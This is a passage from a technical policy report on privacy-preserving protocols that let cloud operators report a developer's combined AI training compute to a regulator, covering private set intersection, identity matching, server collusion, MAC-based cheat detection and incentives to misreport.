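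Malten and colleagues mention a precedent for conditional release, a study of pay differences in Boston in which certain entries in the results became visible only if they met a set threshold. In compute reporting, conditional release would support enforcement because an investigator would know immediately that A supplied 42 units and B supplied 31, and could check these figures against invoices and the developer's own declaration. Operators might also find this easier to accept than routine disclosure, since the regulator would see nothing about their ordinary customers.

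An automatic release leaves no time to check the total, though. If the real total were 97 and a poor estimate made it 108, the regulator would have all four figures before anyone found the mistake. It would be safer to set the threshold for releasing the figures higher than the threshold for answering "above", for example at 120 units. For a total of 108, the regulator would then learn only "above" and use its ordinary powers to request records.

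If the protocol opens operators' figures automatically when a total crosses the threshold, the threshold should be public and fixed in the program that the computing parties run. If it were hidden, a regulator could enter 0 and receive every operator's figure for every developer. Even a public, fixed threshold restricts the computing parties only while they follow that program, which is another reason for them to delete their shares after each count.

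## Matching one developer's jobs across operators

The protocols described so far start with a named query, in which the regulator tells every operator which developer it is asking about. This avoids the need to match jobs across operators, but it discloses the developer's name even to operators that have never dealt with that developer. Any operator might conclude that the developer is under investigation, or warn it.

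A regulator can avoid revealing which developer it is interested in by asking about the same long list of developers every quarter. It can also hide the name by entering it as secret shares. The operators then enter their customer lists and usage figures as shares too, and the computing parties compare the hidden name with every hidden customer and add up the figures for the matches. Neither approach can find a developer that the regulator has never heard of. That requires screening, in which the protocol finds customers whose combined usage at several operators exceeds the compute threshold, without anyone supplying a name.

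In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that operators use private set intersection (PSI) to find such customers. PSI finds the entries that several private lists have in common without revealing the others. One of their concerns was that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell one another about their customers. They asked the antitrust authorities to publish guidance, and noted that these authorities had already accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyberattacks.

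### Why hashed names are not enough

Operators could hash their customers' names and compare the results, but Kolesnikov, Matania and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Multi-party Private Set Intersection from Symmetric-Key Techniques*, call this method naive and insecure. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. The same name always gives the same number, and nobody can run the function backward. The paper reports that companies were still using the method for at least some of their data sharing in 2012.

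Hashed customer names can be recovered because there are too few possible names. Operator A can hash every entry in a national company register and look for the results on operator B's list. An ordinary computer calculates millions of hashes a second, so A would know most of B's customers within minutes. Mixing a secret key into every hash would keep outsiders from doing this. But all the operators need the same key for their hashes to match, so any operator that saw another's hashes could still test names against them.

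### Matching two lists with two secrets

Google has used a better method, called private intersection-sum, to measure advertising. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought something and for how much. Both want to know how much the people who saw the advertisement spent in total, but neither wants to hand over its list. The protocol, which Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, gives the two companies the number of people on both lists and the total those people spent.

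Each side blinds its hashes by raising them to a secret exponent, much as in Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The two exponents can be applied in either order, so a name that both sides have blinded always gives the same number. Neither side can test a guess on its own because it lacks the other's exponent.

Suppose operators A and B each have three large customers and share two of them, the developer and a firm, Q. The arithmetic is modulo 23, A's secret exponent is 3, and B's is 5.

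| Customer | Hash | With A's exponent | With B's exponent | With both | Units at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 31 |
| P (only at A) | 13 | 12 | – | 18 | – |
| Q | 4 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| R (only at B) | 3 | – | 13 | 12 | 25 |

1. A sends 9, 12 and 18 to B in random order.
2. B raises them to its own exponent, which gives 8, 18 and 3, and returns these in a new random order. It also sends its own customers as 2, 12 and 13, again shuffled, each with its usage under homomorphic encryption.
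3. A raises 2, 12 and 13 to its exponent and gets 8, 3 and 12. The 8 and the 3 are also on the list that B returned, so there are two matches.
4. A adds the two matching encrypted figures and sends the result to B, which decrypts it and gets 43.

A cannot tell which of its customers matched, because B shuffled the list before returning it.

In Google's deployment, each pair of companies ran this protocol about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 entries on each list. According to Ion and colleagues, one run took 74 seconds of computing on a single processor core and sent 8.1 megabytes of data. At cloud prices, a run cost 0.084 US cents, three-quarters of it for sending data, and a day's runs cost 84 cents. An operator probably has fewer than 1,000 large AI customers, and a run with 1,000 entries on each list took 0.8 seconds.

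This version's security depends on a form of Diffie–Hellman. Someone who recorded the blinded lists and later broke that form could test company names against them, so the doubts about how long Diffie–Hellman will remain secure apply here too.

### What the sum and the count reveal

Google's lists are long enough to hide individuals, but operators' lists are short. In the example, B can work out both matches from the sum. Its three figures are 31, 12 and 25, and only 31 and 12 add up to 43, so B knows that A also supplies the developer and Q. Ion and colleagues recommend rounding because the last digits of a sum can reveal individual values, but with three customers even rounded figures would often reveal the matches. Having the regulator hold the decryption key would be safer, since the regulator does not know B's individual figures.

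The number of matches also reveals information. If there is only one, the sum is that customer's exact usage. An operator that signs one new customer and sees the count rise from two to three can guess that the new customer also buys from the other operator. It could check this deliberately by submitting a list with only that customer's name. The lengths of the lists also show how many large customers each operator has, unless the operators add invented entries.

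In one variant of the protocol, the side that counts the matches can stop before calculating the sum if it finds too few. When the protocol is used in advertising, this protects individuals. In compute reporting, though, a developer that splits its work between two operators may be their only shared customer, and the safeguard would then suppress the result the regulator most needs.

### Dishonest operators and more than two lists

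The Google protocol assumes semi-honest parties, so it does not stop a dishonest operator from blinding one customer's name with a different exponent so that it never matches. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao, Patel and colleagues) gives a protocol that prevents this by making each side prove that it blinded and shuffled its entries correctly, without revealing its exponent or the order. Either both sides get the result or the protocol stops. In its leanest form, it takes four to five times as much communication as the semi-honest protocol and costs about 25 times as much, though that is still only 13 cents for lists of about a million entries. The proofs cannot show that the lists are complete or accurate.

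Matching two lists at a time is not enough with four operators. A and B together supplied the developer with 73 units, below the threshold of 100. A protocol by Kolesnikov and colleagues matches any number of lists at once, and took 72 seconds for five parties with about a million entries each. But it finds only entries that appear on every list, so if ten operators took part, it would miss the developer, who uses only four.

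*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a protocol for finding entries that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. Its purpose is to detect internet addresses that contact several institutions, which can be a sign of a coordinated attack. Unusually, the protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing with 0 as the secret.

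To find customers that appear at two or more operators, the method gives each customer a straight line whose height is 0 at position 0. In the simpler version, the operators calculate the line's slope from the customer's name and a shared secret key. If the developer's slope is 300, A reports the height at position 1 (300) and B reports the height at position 2 (600). An outside collector without the key doubles A's number and subtracts B's. The result is 0, so the two reports concern the same customer. Reports about different customers would almost certainly give a result other than 0.

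In a test with logs from 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, this method took 170 seconds, while the previous best would have needed days. The collector learns which institutions share each match, and the institutions learn which of their own entries matched. In compute reporting, operator A would therefore find out that the developer also buys elsewhere, which is more than it should learn. The regulator would learn too little, because it would see only which operators share a customer and not how much compute that customer uses, and many ordinary customers use two cloud companies.

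### A total for every customer

A regulator needs each customer's total across all the operators that customer uses, and then a comparison of that total with the compute threshold. The matches should therefore stay split into secret shares, so that the computing parties can add and compare the attached figures without seeing them. *Efficient Linear Multiparty PSI and Extensions to Circuit/Quorum PSI* (Chandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of matching, known as circuit PSI, for several parties. It too covers only entries that all the parties have in common.

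Sorting avoids that restriction:

1. Each operator enters one row per large customer, containing an identifier and a usage figure, both in shares.
2. The computing parties sort the hidden rows by identifier, using secure comparisons, so that rows for the same customer end up next to each other.
3. They add the figures of neighboring rows whose identifiers are equal and compare each total with 100.
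4. They reveal to the regulator only the identifiers whose totals are at or above 100.

In *Mastic*, Mouris, Patton and colleagues (2025) expect this approach to be slow, but they are considering a very large number of participants. Ten operators with 400 large customers each would enter 4,000 rows, and a standard sorting method would need about 140,000 comparisons to sort them. At the speed that Escudero and colleagues measured for three computing parties, one of them possibly malicious, the comparisons would take about a second. Waiting for messages between distant servers might add a minute or two.

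Mastic itself uses two servers that narrow down the identifiers one binary digit at a time. Suppose the developer's identifier is 101, Q's is 100, P's is 010 and R's is 011. Operator A supplied 9 units to Q and 30 to P. B's figures are in the table above, and C and D served only the developer.

| Identifier begins with | Total units | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | Drop the group |
| 1 | 129 | Look at the next digit |
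| 10 | 129 | Look at the next digit |
| 11 | 0 | Drop the group |
| 100 (Q) | 21 | Below the threshold |
| 101 (the developer) | 108 | Report |

The servers can drop a whole group when its total is below 100, since no customer in it can have used more than that total. This greatly reduces the search when identifiers are long. The design keeps individual figures private even if one of the two servers is malicious, but both servers see the group totals and the final figure of 108. Sorting reveals less, and the extra computation is manageable for a few thousand rows.

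### Who counts as one customer

All of these protocols match identifiers only if they are identical. Ion and colleagues assume that both sides already use the same identifiers and treat finding suitable ones as a separate problem. For operators, finding suitable identifiers may be harder than matching them. One operator may have recorded a customer as "Ltd" and another as "Limited", a Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a company may have changed its name between two contracts.

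Corporate structure is a harder problem. The developer might buy from A and B under its own name, from C through a subsidiary and from D through a reseller. Screening would then find three customers with 73, 20 and 15 units, none above the threshold, even though every operator had entered correct figures.

A common code for each customer would avoid mismatches in spelling. One candidate is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to a trade. Its public records show a company's direct and ultimate parents, if the company has reported them. But many companies that don't trade in financial markets have no LEI, and every subsidiary has its own, so each operator would have to look up the ultimate parent and enter that company's code. Because the codes are public, hashing them is no safer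 than hashing names. A regulator could instead issue each customer a long random number, which outsiders could not guess, though the regulator could still test every number it had issued against the hashes.

The operators would also need one definition of "parent". LEI records follow accounting rules, under which the parent is the company whose consolidated accounts include the subsidiary. Beneficial-ownership rules identify people instead. The American definition that Egan and Heim quote covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. A person with 30% of two rival developers would be a beneficial owner of both, and adding the rivals' usage together would cause a false alarm. If two companies owned equal shares of a joint venture, one operator could assign it to the first owner and another operator to the second, which would split the venture's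 usage between them. Counting the venture's usage toward both owners would prevent this.

Registers of beneficial owners can help expose shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and hide who controls them. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped the US register due to open in January 2024 would do this. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so it no longer helps expose American shell companies.

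### Know-your-customer checks

Where registers are incomplete, operators have to establish the links themselves through KYC checks. Egan and Heim propose that operators collect a large customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and an identifier such as a tax number, and verify these against government records. If a customer rents the compute out to others, operators would investigate who the final users are. Egan and Heim consider this practical because companies already give their banks the same information and orders this large usually go through a sales team.

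Egan and Heim would require these checks only for compute on the scale of the largest models, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of that level. If the level were 100 units and each operator counted only its own sales, the developer in the running example would not trigger even the first warning, since its largest supplier, A, provided only 42. They recognize that operators would have to share information to catch a customer who splits its purchases. But operators can only match customers they have already identified, so the checks would have to start at a much lower level, perhaps a few units, and cover many more companies.

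In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broad duty of this kind, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain large AI models. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to suppliers outside the United States. Egan and Heim had also warned of this effect if the United States acted alone. The department had not issued a final rule when Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI training requirement, was revoked.

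More recent American requirements come from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows companies to apply, case by case, to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Applicants must describe the recipient's KYC procedures and list the intended remote users who are in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The government therefore gets these users' names and some information about their parents, but only for these applications, and applicants do not have to state how much compute each user will get.

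Ultimate parents also matter under the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access, which gives many more operators a reason to investigate who owns their customers. Operators could reuse that information for matching, but they would still need to agree on a common identifier.

Poor identity data harms screening more than it harms named queries. A regulator that names a developer can list every subsidiary it knows of, and each operator can then enter its total for the whole list. Screening is meant to find developers that the regulator doesn't know about. Some of these will be new, but those that are hiding are likely to use shell companies and resellers, and screening finds them only if the operators' checks have already revealed who is behind those companies.

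### Linking jobs as well as customers

Even perfect identity data gives only a customer's total compute, whereas the European and Californian laws count compute per model. Egan and Heim note that development involves repeated trials, so a developer's total usage could be two to four times the compute of the final training run. If so, that run might account for only 27 to 54 of the 108 units.

Operators would need an identifier for each job to match jobs directly, but the procedure Seferis and Fist propose for combining jobs doesn't include one. A regulator could require developers to register each training run and give its number to every operator involved. An honest developer could then show that its 108 units had gone into three separate models. But a dishonest developer would register the same run under a different number for each operator, so the regulator should check that jobs with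 different numbers are really separate before leaving any out of the total.

For jobs that run side by side, A and B could use private intersection-sum on traffic records. A would enter the internet addresses to which its large jobs send data and the amount sent to each, and B would enter the addresses of the servers it rents out. The result would be the total data sent from A's jobs to B's customers. The test by Arpaci and colleagues suggests that lists of this size are manageable. Plain hashes would be no safer here than for company names, because IPv4, which is still common, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses.

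Traffic records are much less useful for stages that run one after another, because the developer needs to move the half-finished model only once. Seferis and Fist suggest that regulators may eventually need chips that produce signed evidence of their work, especially if it becomes possible to train the parts of a model with almost no communication between them. They cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

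## Collusion and cheating during the computation

After the operators enter their figures, several computing parties might pool their shares to read the figures, or one might send false messages to change the answer. Cryptography protects against false messages much better than against pooling, because the parties can follow the protocol perfectly and pool their shares afterward, and nothing in their messages would show it.

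### What each coalition can learn

Under the definition Zhu and colleagues use, a breach occurs when a coalition learns more than the result, its own members' figures and whatever follows from the two. The table applies this definition to four layouts. It assumes that only the regulator receives the result, which is a yes or no, and that everyone follows the protocol but may pool what they see. The three servers in the third row use a scheme in which any two pieces are enough to reconstruct a figure, while the other rows require all the pieces. In the last row, the regulator runs one server and the operators jointly run the other.

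| Layout | Two operators | Regulator with one operator | All servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators run it | Their own two figures | The answer and that operator's figure | Nothing new, since the four operators already hold the four figures |
| Two outside servers | Their own two figures | The answer and that operator's figure | All four figures |
| Three servers, honest majority | Their own two figures | The answer and that operator's figure | All four figures; any two servers are enough |
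| Regulator as one party | Their own two figures | All four figures if that operator can copy the joint server's shares; otherwise the answer and its own figure | All four figures |

The last layout is the most vulnerable to collusion, because a regulator that already runs one server needs only one accomplice, who could be an employee with access to the operators' server.

Changing the answer is easier than reading the figures if the protocol was built for semi-honest servers. Any one server can add 1,000 to its share, which changes the total from 108 to 1,108, or 84 after wrapping. Protocols that withstand malicious servers prevent this unless enough servers collude to read the figures anyway. Operators can also change the answer by entering false figures, which none of these protections detects.

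### Keeping the servers apart

Two organizations can best be trusted not to collude when both would lose by it. For example, an operators' association would lose its members' trust if their figures leaked, and a regulator would fail at its job if someone suppressed a finding that a developer was above the compute threshold. Two rival operators are a less reliable pair. Each wants to hide its figures from the other because they compete for customers, but both earn money from a developer that stays below the threshold, so servers they run protect the privacy of the figures better than the correctness of the result.

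Contracts can forbid a server's staff from exporting shares, require them to delete the shares after each count, and allow inspections. But penalties deter collusion only if someone might discover it, and it is hard to detect two administrators copying their shares onto a memory stick. Evidence would have to come from access logs or an insider. Competition authorities have the same problem with secret cartels, and many waive penalties for the first company that confesses. A similar rule would give each server's owner a reason to distrust the other.

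A person with administrator rights on both servers can do alone what would otherwise require the servers to collude, as can a contractor that backs up both machines or a software supplier whose updates both install. The servers therefore need separate staff and separate clouds, and someone other than the supplier should check the program before it runs. Deleting shares also protects against a hacker who breaks into one server in March and the other in June, because the second server no longer has its March shares by then.

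Using separate clouds is a problem here because the obvious suppliers are the operators whose figures the servers hold. As noted earlier, if there are two servers, at least one should run on hardware that none of the operators controls. If there are three servers and any two can restore a figure, at least two should run on such hardware. Otherwise, if one server ran on A's hardware and another on B's, A and B could together read C's and D's figures, even if a university and an auditor were formally in charge of the servers. A regulator should therefore count coalitions by who owns the machines. Keeping two servers off the operators' hardware is cheap, since an ordinary machine in a university or government building can handle a quarterly count.

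### Catching a false share

*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced SPDZ, a protocol that keeps inputs private and detects false shares as long as one server is honest. It gives every hidden number a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that nobody can calculate without a secret key. The tag is the number multiplied by the key. The servers hold the number, the tag and the key only in shares.

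In this example, two servers add the four figures. The arithmetic wraps around at the prime 1,031, as it did for Shamir's method. The key is 17. Server 1 holds one piece of it, 600, and server 2 holds the other, 448.

| Operator | Figure | Tag | Figure, server 1 | Figure, server 2 | Tag, server 1 | Tag, server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 714 | 617 | 456 | 250 | 464 |
| B | 31 | 527 | 94 | 968 | 901 | 657 |
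| C | 20 | 340 | 733 | 318 | 88 | 252 |
| D | 15 | 255 | 405 | 641 | 512 | 774 |
| Sum modulo 1,031 | 108 | 805 | 818 | 321 | 720 | 85 |

Each server adds up its own columns. They then announce 818 and 321, which give 108. To check this total, each server multiplies it by its piece of the key and subtracts the product from its share of the tag:

- Server 1 calculates 720 − 600 × 108, which wraps to 873.
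- Server 2 calculates 85 − 448 × 108, which wraps to 158.

The two results add up to 1,031, which wraps to 0, so the total passes.

Suppose server 2 announces 311 instead of 321 to push the total down to 98. The same calculations with 98 give 687 and 514, which add up to 1,201 and wrap to 170, so the check fails. To hide the change, server 2 would have to lower its result by exactly 170, its error of 10 multiplied by the key, which it doesn't know. A guess succeeds once in 1,031 tries, or less than once in 10^19 with a 64-bit prime.

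The servers have to commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise, server 2 could wait for the 687 and reply with 344. In the original protocol, they open the key after committing, when it is too late to exploit it, and use a new key for the next count. They also save time by postponing the check until just before revealing the answer. They multiply every number they have opened by a random factor, add the results and check them all at once. In a count that reveals only a yes or no, the servers would check the masked numbers from the comparison this way.

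Operators can't calculate their own tags because nobody knows the key. The servers therefore prepare a tagged random number in advance, say 700, and reveal the number only to A. A subtracts 700 from its figure, 42, and announces the result, which wraps to 373. The servers add this result to their shares and adjust the tag using their pieces of the key. They now hold shares of 42 with a valid tag.

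This check fails when the arithmetic wraps at 1,024, as Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018) point out in *SPDZ2k*. A server could add 512 to its share of the hidden difference between the total and the compute threshold. If the total is 108, the difference changes from 8 to 520, whose top bit is 1, so the answer becomes "below". The matching change to the tag is 512 times the key, which wraps to 0 whenever the key is even, so the check would miss the fraud for half of all keys. *SPDZ2k* solves this by calculating with extra bits that don't count toward the result. With 40 extra bits, a false value passes less than once in a trillion tries. Preparing the multiplications then takes roughly twice as much communication as in a comparable protocol with a prime modulus.

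Pairwise masking needs a different safeguard because a central server alone adds up the masked values. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) adds an outside notary for hospitals that train a model together. The notary publishes random multipliers, which each hospital uses to condense its long list of numbers into one tag. The server's total, condensed the same way, must equal the sum of the tags. This would not work for a single compute figure, because the notary could recover the figure from its tag. If the multiplier were 9, A's tag would be 378, and the notary could divide it by 9 to get 42.

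### Naming the cheater

When a MAC check fails, SPDZ stops without showing who cheated. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2014), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, object that a single malicious party can therefore block every count without being accused. Under their stricter standard, a protocol may stop only if all honest parties agree on the identity of at least one cheater.

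Their method commits every server to its input and to random numbers prepared in advance. Each server broadcasts its messages with zero-knowledge proofs that they follow from those committed values. If a proof fails, everyone knows which server sent it, and the others can exclude that server and start again. An outside server is easy to replace. If the operators run the calculation themselves, an excluded operator must still enter its figure, because leaving out D would lower the total to 93.

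Such proofs are slow. *Efficient Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort* describes a faster design based on signatures that servers can add together as they add the hidden numbers. In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023) still saw a substantial performance gap between protocols that name a cheater and those that just stop.

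Agreement among the honest parties may also be of little use to a regulator outside the protocol. With two servers, the honest one knows that the other cheated, but the cheater can make the same accusation. To impose a fine, the regulator needs evidence it can check itself.

### Cheating that risks exposure

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010; full version of a 2007 paper) defines a third kind of participant, between semi-honest and malicious. A covert party does not want to be caught, but will cheat if it expects to go undetected. A protocol for such parties guarantees that honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, the deterrence factor ε. An undetected attempt may expose figures or change the answer.

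Their protocol for two servers uses garbled circuits. One server builds several copies of the circuit, and the other opens all but one at random to inspect them. With three copies, a single faulty one escapes inspection one time in three. The builder could also sabotage the labels for one value of an input bit and watch whether the other server fails, so the protocol splits each input bit into random pieces. With *ℓ* circuits and *m* pieces per bit,

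ε = (1 − 1/*ℓ*) × (1 − 2^(1 − *m*))

Three circuits and three pieces give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. The method for malicious servers described earlier needs at least 40 circuits. In the strongest version of the definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing about the other party's input.

Detection alone convinces only the server that was cheated. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) adds a certificate that any third party can check. It uses a signed form of oblivious transfer, a technique in which the receiver picks one of several messages without the sender learning which. A cheater has to supply signed answers for every possible choice of circuits to inspect before it can know which choice the other server made. If the servers simply signed all their messages, a cheater could see which circuits the other server wanted to inspect and quit before incriminating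 itself. Publishing those messages might also expose the honest server's input, whereas the certificate reveals nothing about it. Nobody can forge a certificate against an innocent party.

Asharov and Orlandi also calculate that cheating is unprofitable if ε exceeds the gain from successful cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught, both measured against honest behavior. Suppose a successful fraud is worth $10 million. If exposure costs the cheater $10 million in a business partner's trust, ε has to exceed 1/2. If a certificate leads to a fine and other losses totaling $90 million, ε only has to exceed 1/10. Higher penalties therefore allow a faster protocol, because a smaller ε requires fewer copies of the circuit.

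### Learning the answer and stopping the others

MACs and certificates cannot force a server to finish. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that when two computers flip a coin by exchanging messages, one can bias the result by quitting early. At every point, each computer has a default result that it would use if the other quit. These defaults are independent at the start and should agree at the end, so at some point one computer must know more about the result than the other, and it can quit if it dislikes the likely result. If the two always agree when both are honest, a cheater can bias the coin by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), where *r* is the number of rounds, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds. The same holds for larger groups if half of the members are faulty.

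The result extends to other calculations because a perfectly fair protocol for them could often be used to flip a fair coin. Without an honest majority, one side can in general learn the answer and stop the other from learning it. There are exceptions, such as the millionaires' problem, for which *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) gives a fair protocol. That protocol needs about as many rounds as there are possible inputs, and it doesn't help servers that hold shares. If either server picks its share at random, the top bit of the sum of two shares, wrapped at 1,024, is random too, so a fair protocol for finding that bit would also be a fair coin flip, which Cleve ruled out.

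Fairness matters little if only the regulator receives the answer, because no server can then wait to see "above" before deciding to quit. If the developer is also entitled to the answer, the servers should deliver the regulator's shares first. Otherwise, a server colluding with the developer could learn the result and withhold it from the regulator. The arrangement is weak when the regulator runs one of two servers and both servers are entitled to the answer, because the operators' server could see "above" first and stop.

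A server can still quit without knowing the result, for instance because it knows that the developer is an important customer. Groce and Katz, who study self-interested parties in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, point out that an earlier impossibility result concerned parties with no incentive to compute the answer even if fairness were guaranteed. Operators that expect to lose business from an "above" result are in much the same position, so the law has to give them an incentive.

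### What protection costs

In the tests by Escudero and colleagues, protection against one malicious party made comparisons about nine times slower with three parties and 63 times slower with two. The amount of data rose by factors of about 14 and 34, respectively. The overhead can be much smaller. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), two servers run a client's data through a decision tree, which is a series of comparisons. Malicious security added about 3 kilobytes to an upload of around 210 kilobytes, and the client needed a thousandth of a millisecond to verify the result, but each server did an extra 81 milliseconds of work for every leaf of the tree.

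Even the original SPDZ would be fast enough for a quarterly count. In 2012, three computers on a local network took about 13 milliseconds to prepare a 64-bit multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. At that speed, 300 comparisons with 120 multiplications each would take about eight minutes to prepare and two seconds to run. A regulator could compare speeds for its own program, since Keller's *MP-SPDZ* runs the same code under 30 protocol variants with different levels of security.

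### Which level suits a few regulated companies

Operators fit the covert model well. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and institutions that would not risk the embarrassment of being caught, and here a regulator knows every participant and can fine any of them. Because the counts are repeated each quarter, a server that cheated in every one for two years would have one chance in 256 of escaping detection at ε = 1/2. A certificate would give the regulator evidence it could take to court, whereas a failed MAC check shows only that somebody cheated.

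Covert security assumes that whoever cheats also bears the penalty. A hacker who takes over an operator's server does not, and a foreign intelligence service may not care whether it is caught. Such an attacker may need to succeed only once, because rivals' figures cannot be made secret again once leaked. The model was also designed to save computing time, and De Viti and colleagues advise weighing the risk against the delay and bandwidth that users can accept. A quarterly count can run slowly and use a lot of bandwidth, so there is little reason to accept a 50% or even a 10% chance that cheating succeeds.

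The better choice is a protocol that withstands malicious servers, with identifiable abort and signed evidence that the regulator can check. Operators would also have to choose how many dishonest servers to tolerate. A three-server protocol that assumes an honest majority can finish the count even if one server quits, but any two servers can collude to read everything. SPDZ keeps the figures secret as long as one server is honest, but any server can block the count. For a few companies under a legal duty to cooperate, blocking is the lesser danger, because the regulator can fine the server's owner and repeat the count, whereas a leak can't be undone.

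## False and missing reports

Even if every computing party follows the protocol exactly, the answer can be wrong if operators enter false figures. If A enters 30 instead of 42, the total is 96 and the regulator receives the answer "below". No MAC check fails, because the protocol has correctly added the numbers it received. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) acknowledge this limit in *Prio*, a system for collecting private statistics from many devices. They call a system robust if dishonest participants can distort the result only by misreporting their own values. Prio can reject a car's reported speed of 100,000 kilometers per hour, but not a false speed that is believable.

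| What happens | True total | Computed total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters 30 instead of 42 | 108 | 96 | Below (wrong) |
| C mistypes its 20 as 2 | 108 | 90 | Below (wrong) |
| D is outside the scheme | 108 | 93 | Below (wrong) |
| D supplied only 5, and a fifth operator that supplied nothing enters 4 | 98 | 102 | Above (wrong) |

The true total is 108 units, and any total of 100 or more counts as "above" the compute threshold, so an operator has to hide at least 9 units to change the answer. Each of the four operators supplied more than 9 units, so any one of them could change the answer alone.

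An operator outside the scheme is harder to notice than one that fails to report. If D is required to take part and sends nothing, the count stops and the regulator asks why. But the count finishes normally if D was never on the list, because its usage is treated as zero. D needs only about 1,200 H100s to supply its 15 units in a year, and a company of that size could easily be missing from a list of large operators.

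### Who gains from a false figure

An operator may lose some of its revenue from a large customer if that customer has to delay a model or comes under investigation, so it has a reason to underreport the customer's usage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own models, which gives them a reason to underreport their own usage and overreport a rival developer's. Checking the invoices would expose an exaggerated figure, but the investigation could still delay the rival.

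Operator A does not know the total, so it cannot tell how much to hide, or whether hiding anything would help. The developer knows the total and could tell A that hiding 9 units is enough. A false report is therefore most dangerous when the developer and one operator cooperate.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out when parties gain by lying in a joint calculation. In their model, each party sends a 0 or a 1 to a trusted center, which announces a yes or no to everyone. Each party wants above all to know the right answer, but would also like the others to get it wrong. The paper compares the parties to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would prefer to be the only author.

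If the inputs are independent of one another, telling the truth is the best reply to truthful partners unless the calculation has one of two properties:

- It is reversible, meaning that some party can always flip the result by flipping its input. An example is whether the number of 1s is even. A party that lies can reverse the announced answer and be the only one to know the truth.
- It is dominated, meaning that one party's input can settle the result. If the question is whether anyone has a 1, a party with a 1 already knows the answer and can enter 0 to mislead the others.

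A majority vote among three parties has neither property, because a party that lies may mislead itself as well.

The same reasoning applies to compute figures. If the operators receive the exact sum, A can enter 30 instead of its true 42, receive a total of 96, add back the missing 12 and be the only operator to know that the true total is 108. If they learn only whether the sum reaches the threshold of 100, A learns less by lying. After entering 30 and receiving "below", it knows only that the true total is between 42 and 111. An operator that has supplied 100 units or more by itself knows the answer before the count begins. With the European threshold of 10 units, all four operators know the answer in advance because each has supplied at least that much.

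Shoham and Tennenholtz also let the center pay the parties. If the parties' inputs are correlated, arbitrarily small payments are enough to make truthful reporting each party's best choice for any yes-or-no question. The center bases each party's payment on how its report fits with the others', so that a lie loses money on average. But the payments can be this small only because misleading the others is a secondary aim in the model. They would have to be much larger for an operator with a valuable contract to protect.

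The more serious problem is that the model assumes the parties want to know the right answer. Operators may not receive an answer, and A may just want it to be "below". A lower entry can never turn "below" into "above", so if nobody checks, A's safest choice is to enter 0. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the model to parties that also want to hide their own inputs and learn the others', and analyzed all 24 ways of ranking the four wishes, but none of the four is a wish for a particular answer. Truthful reporting therefore requires checks and penalties outside the calculation.

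### How likely detection has to be

A false report does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose A charges the developer $60 million a year, about $2 per chip-hour for 3,400 H100s, and would lose $20 million in profit if the developer left. American export law offers a possible model for the penalty. BIS's web page *Penalties* lists the maximum administrative fine per violation as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a law on compute reports copied this rule and treated the year's contract as the transaction, the fine could reach $120 million. At that maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in six (20/120) to make a false report unprofitable, assuming A keeps its profit even if caught. With a flat fine of $374,474, the false report would be profitable even if A were certain to be caught.

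In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawful exports to China, a sum the legal website Mondaq (2026) describes as twice the value of the transactions. But BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, according to another Mondaq article. If A expected to pay half the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three. Peters, a senior BIS official, considers even the maximum fines too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

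The bureau can also bar a company from every transaction its regulations cover. An operator that could no longer buy advanced chips might lose far more than $120 million, so even a small chance of a ban could deter it. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, which may matter more to the employees who prepare the figures than a fine on the company.

Honest mistakes need different treatment, or operators will hide them. In export cases, a company that promptly discloses its own violation can receive a lower penalty. A compute law could similarly let C correct its figure from 2 to 20 with little or no penalty if it did so before an auditor found the error.

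### Range proofs

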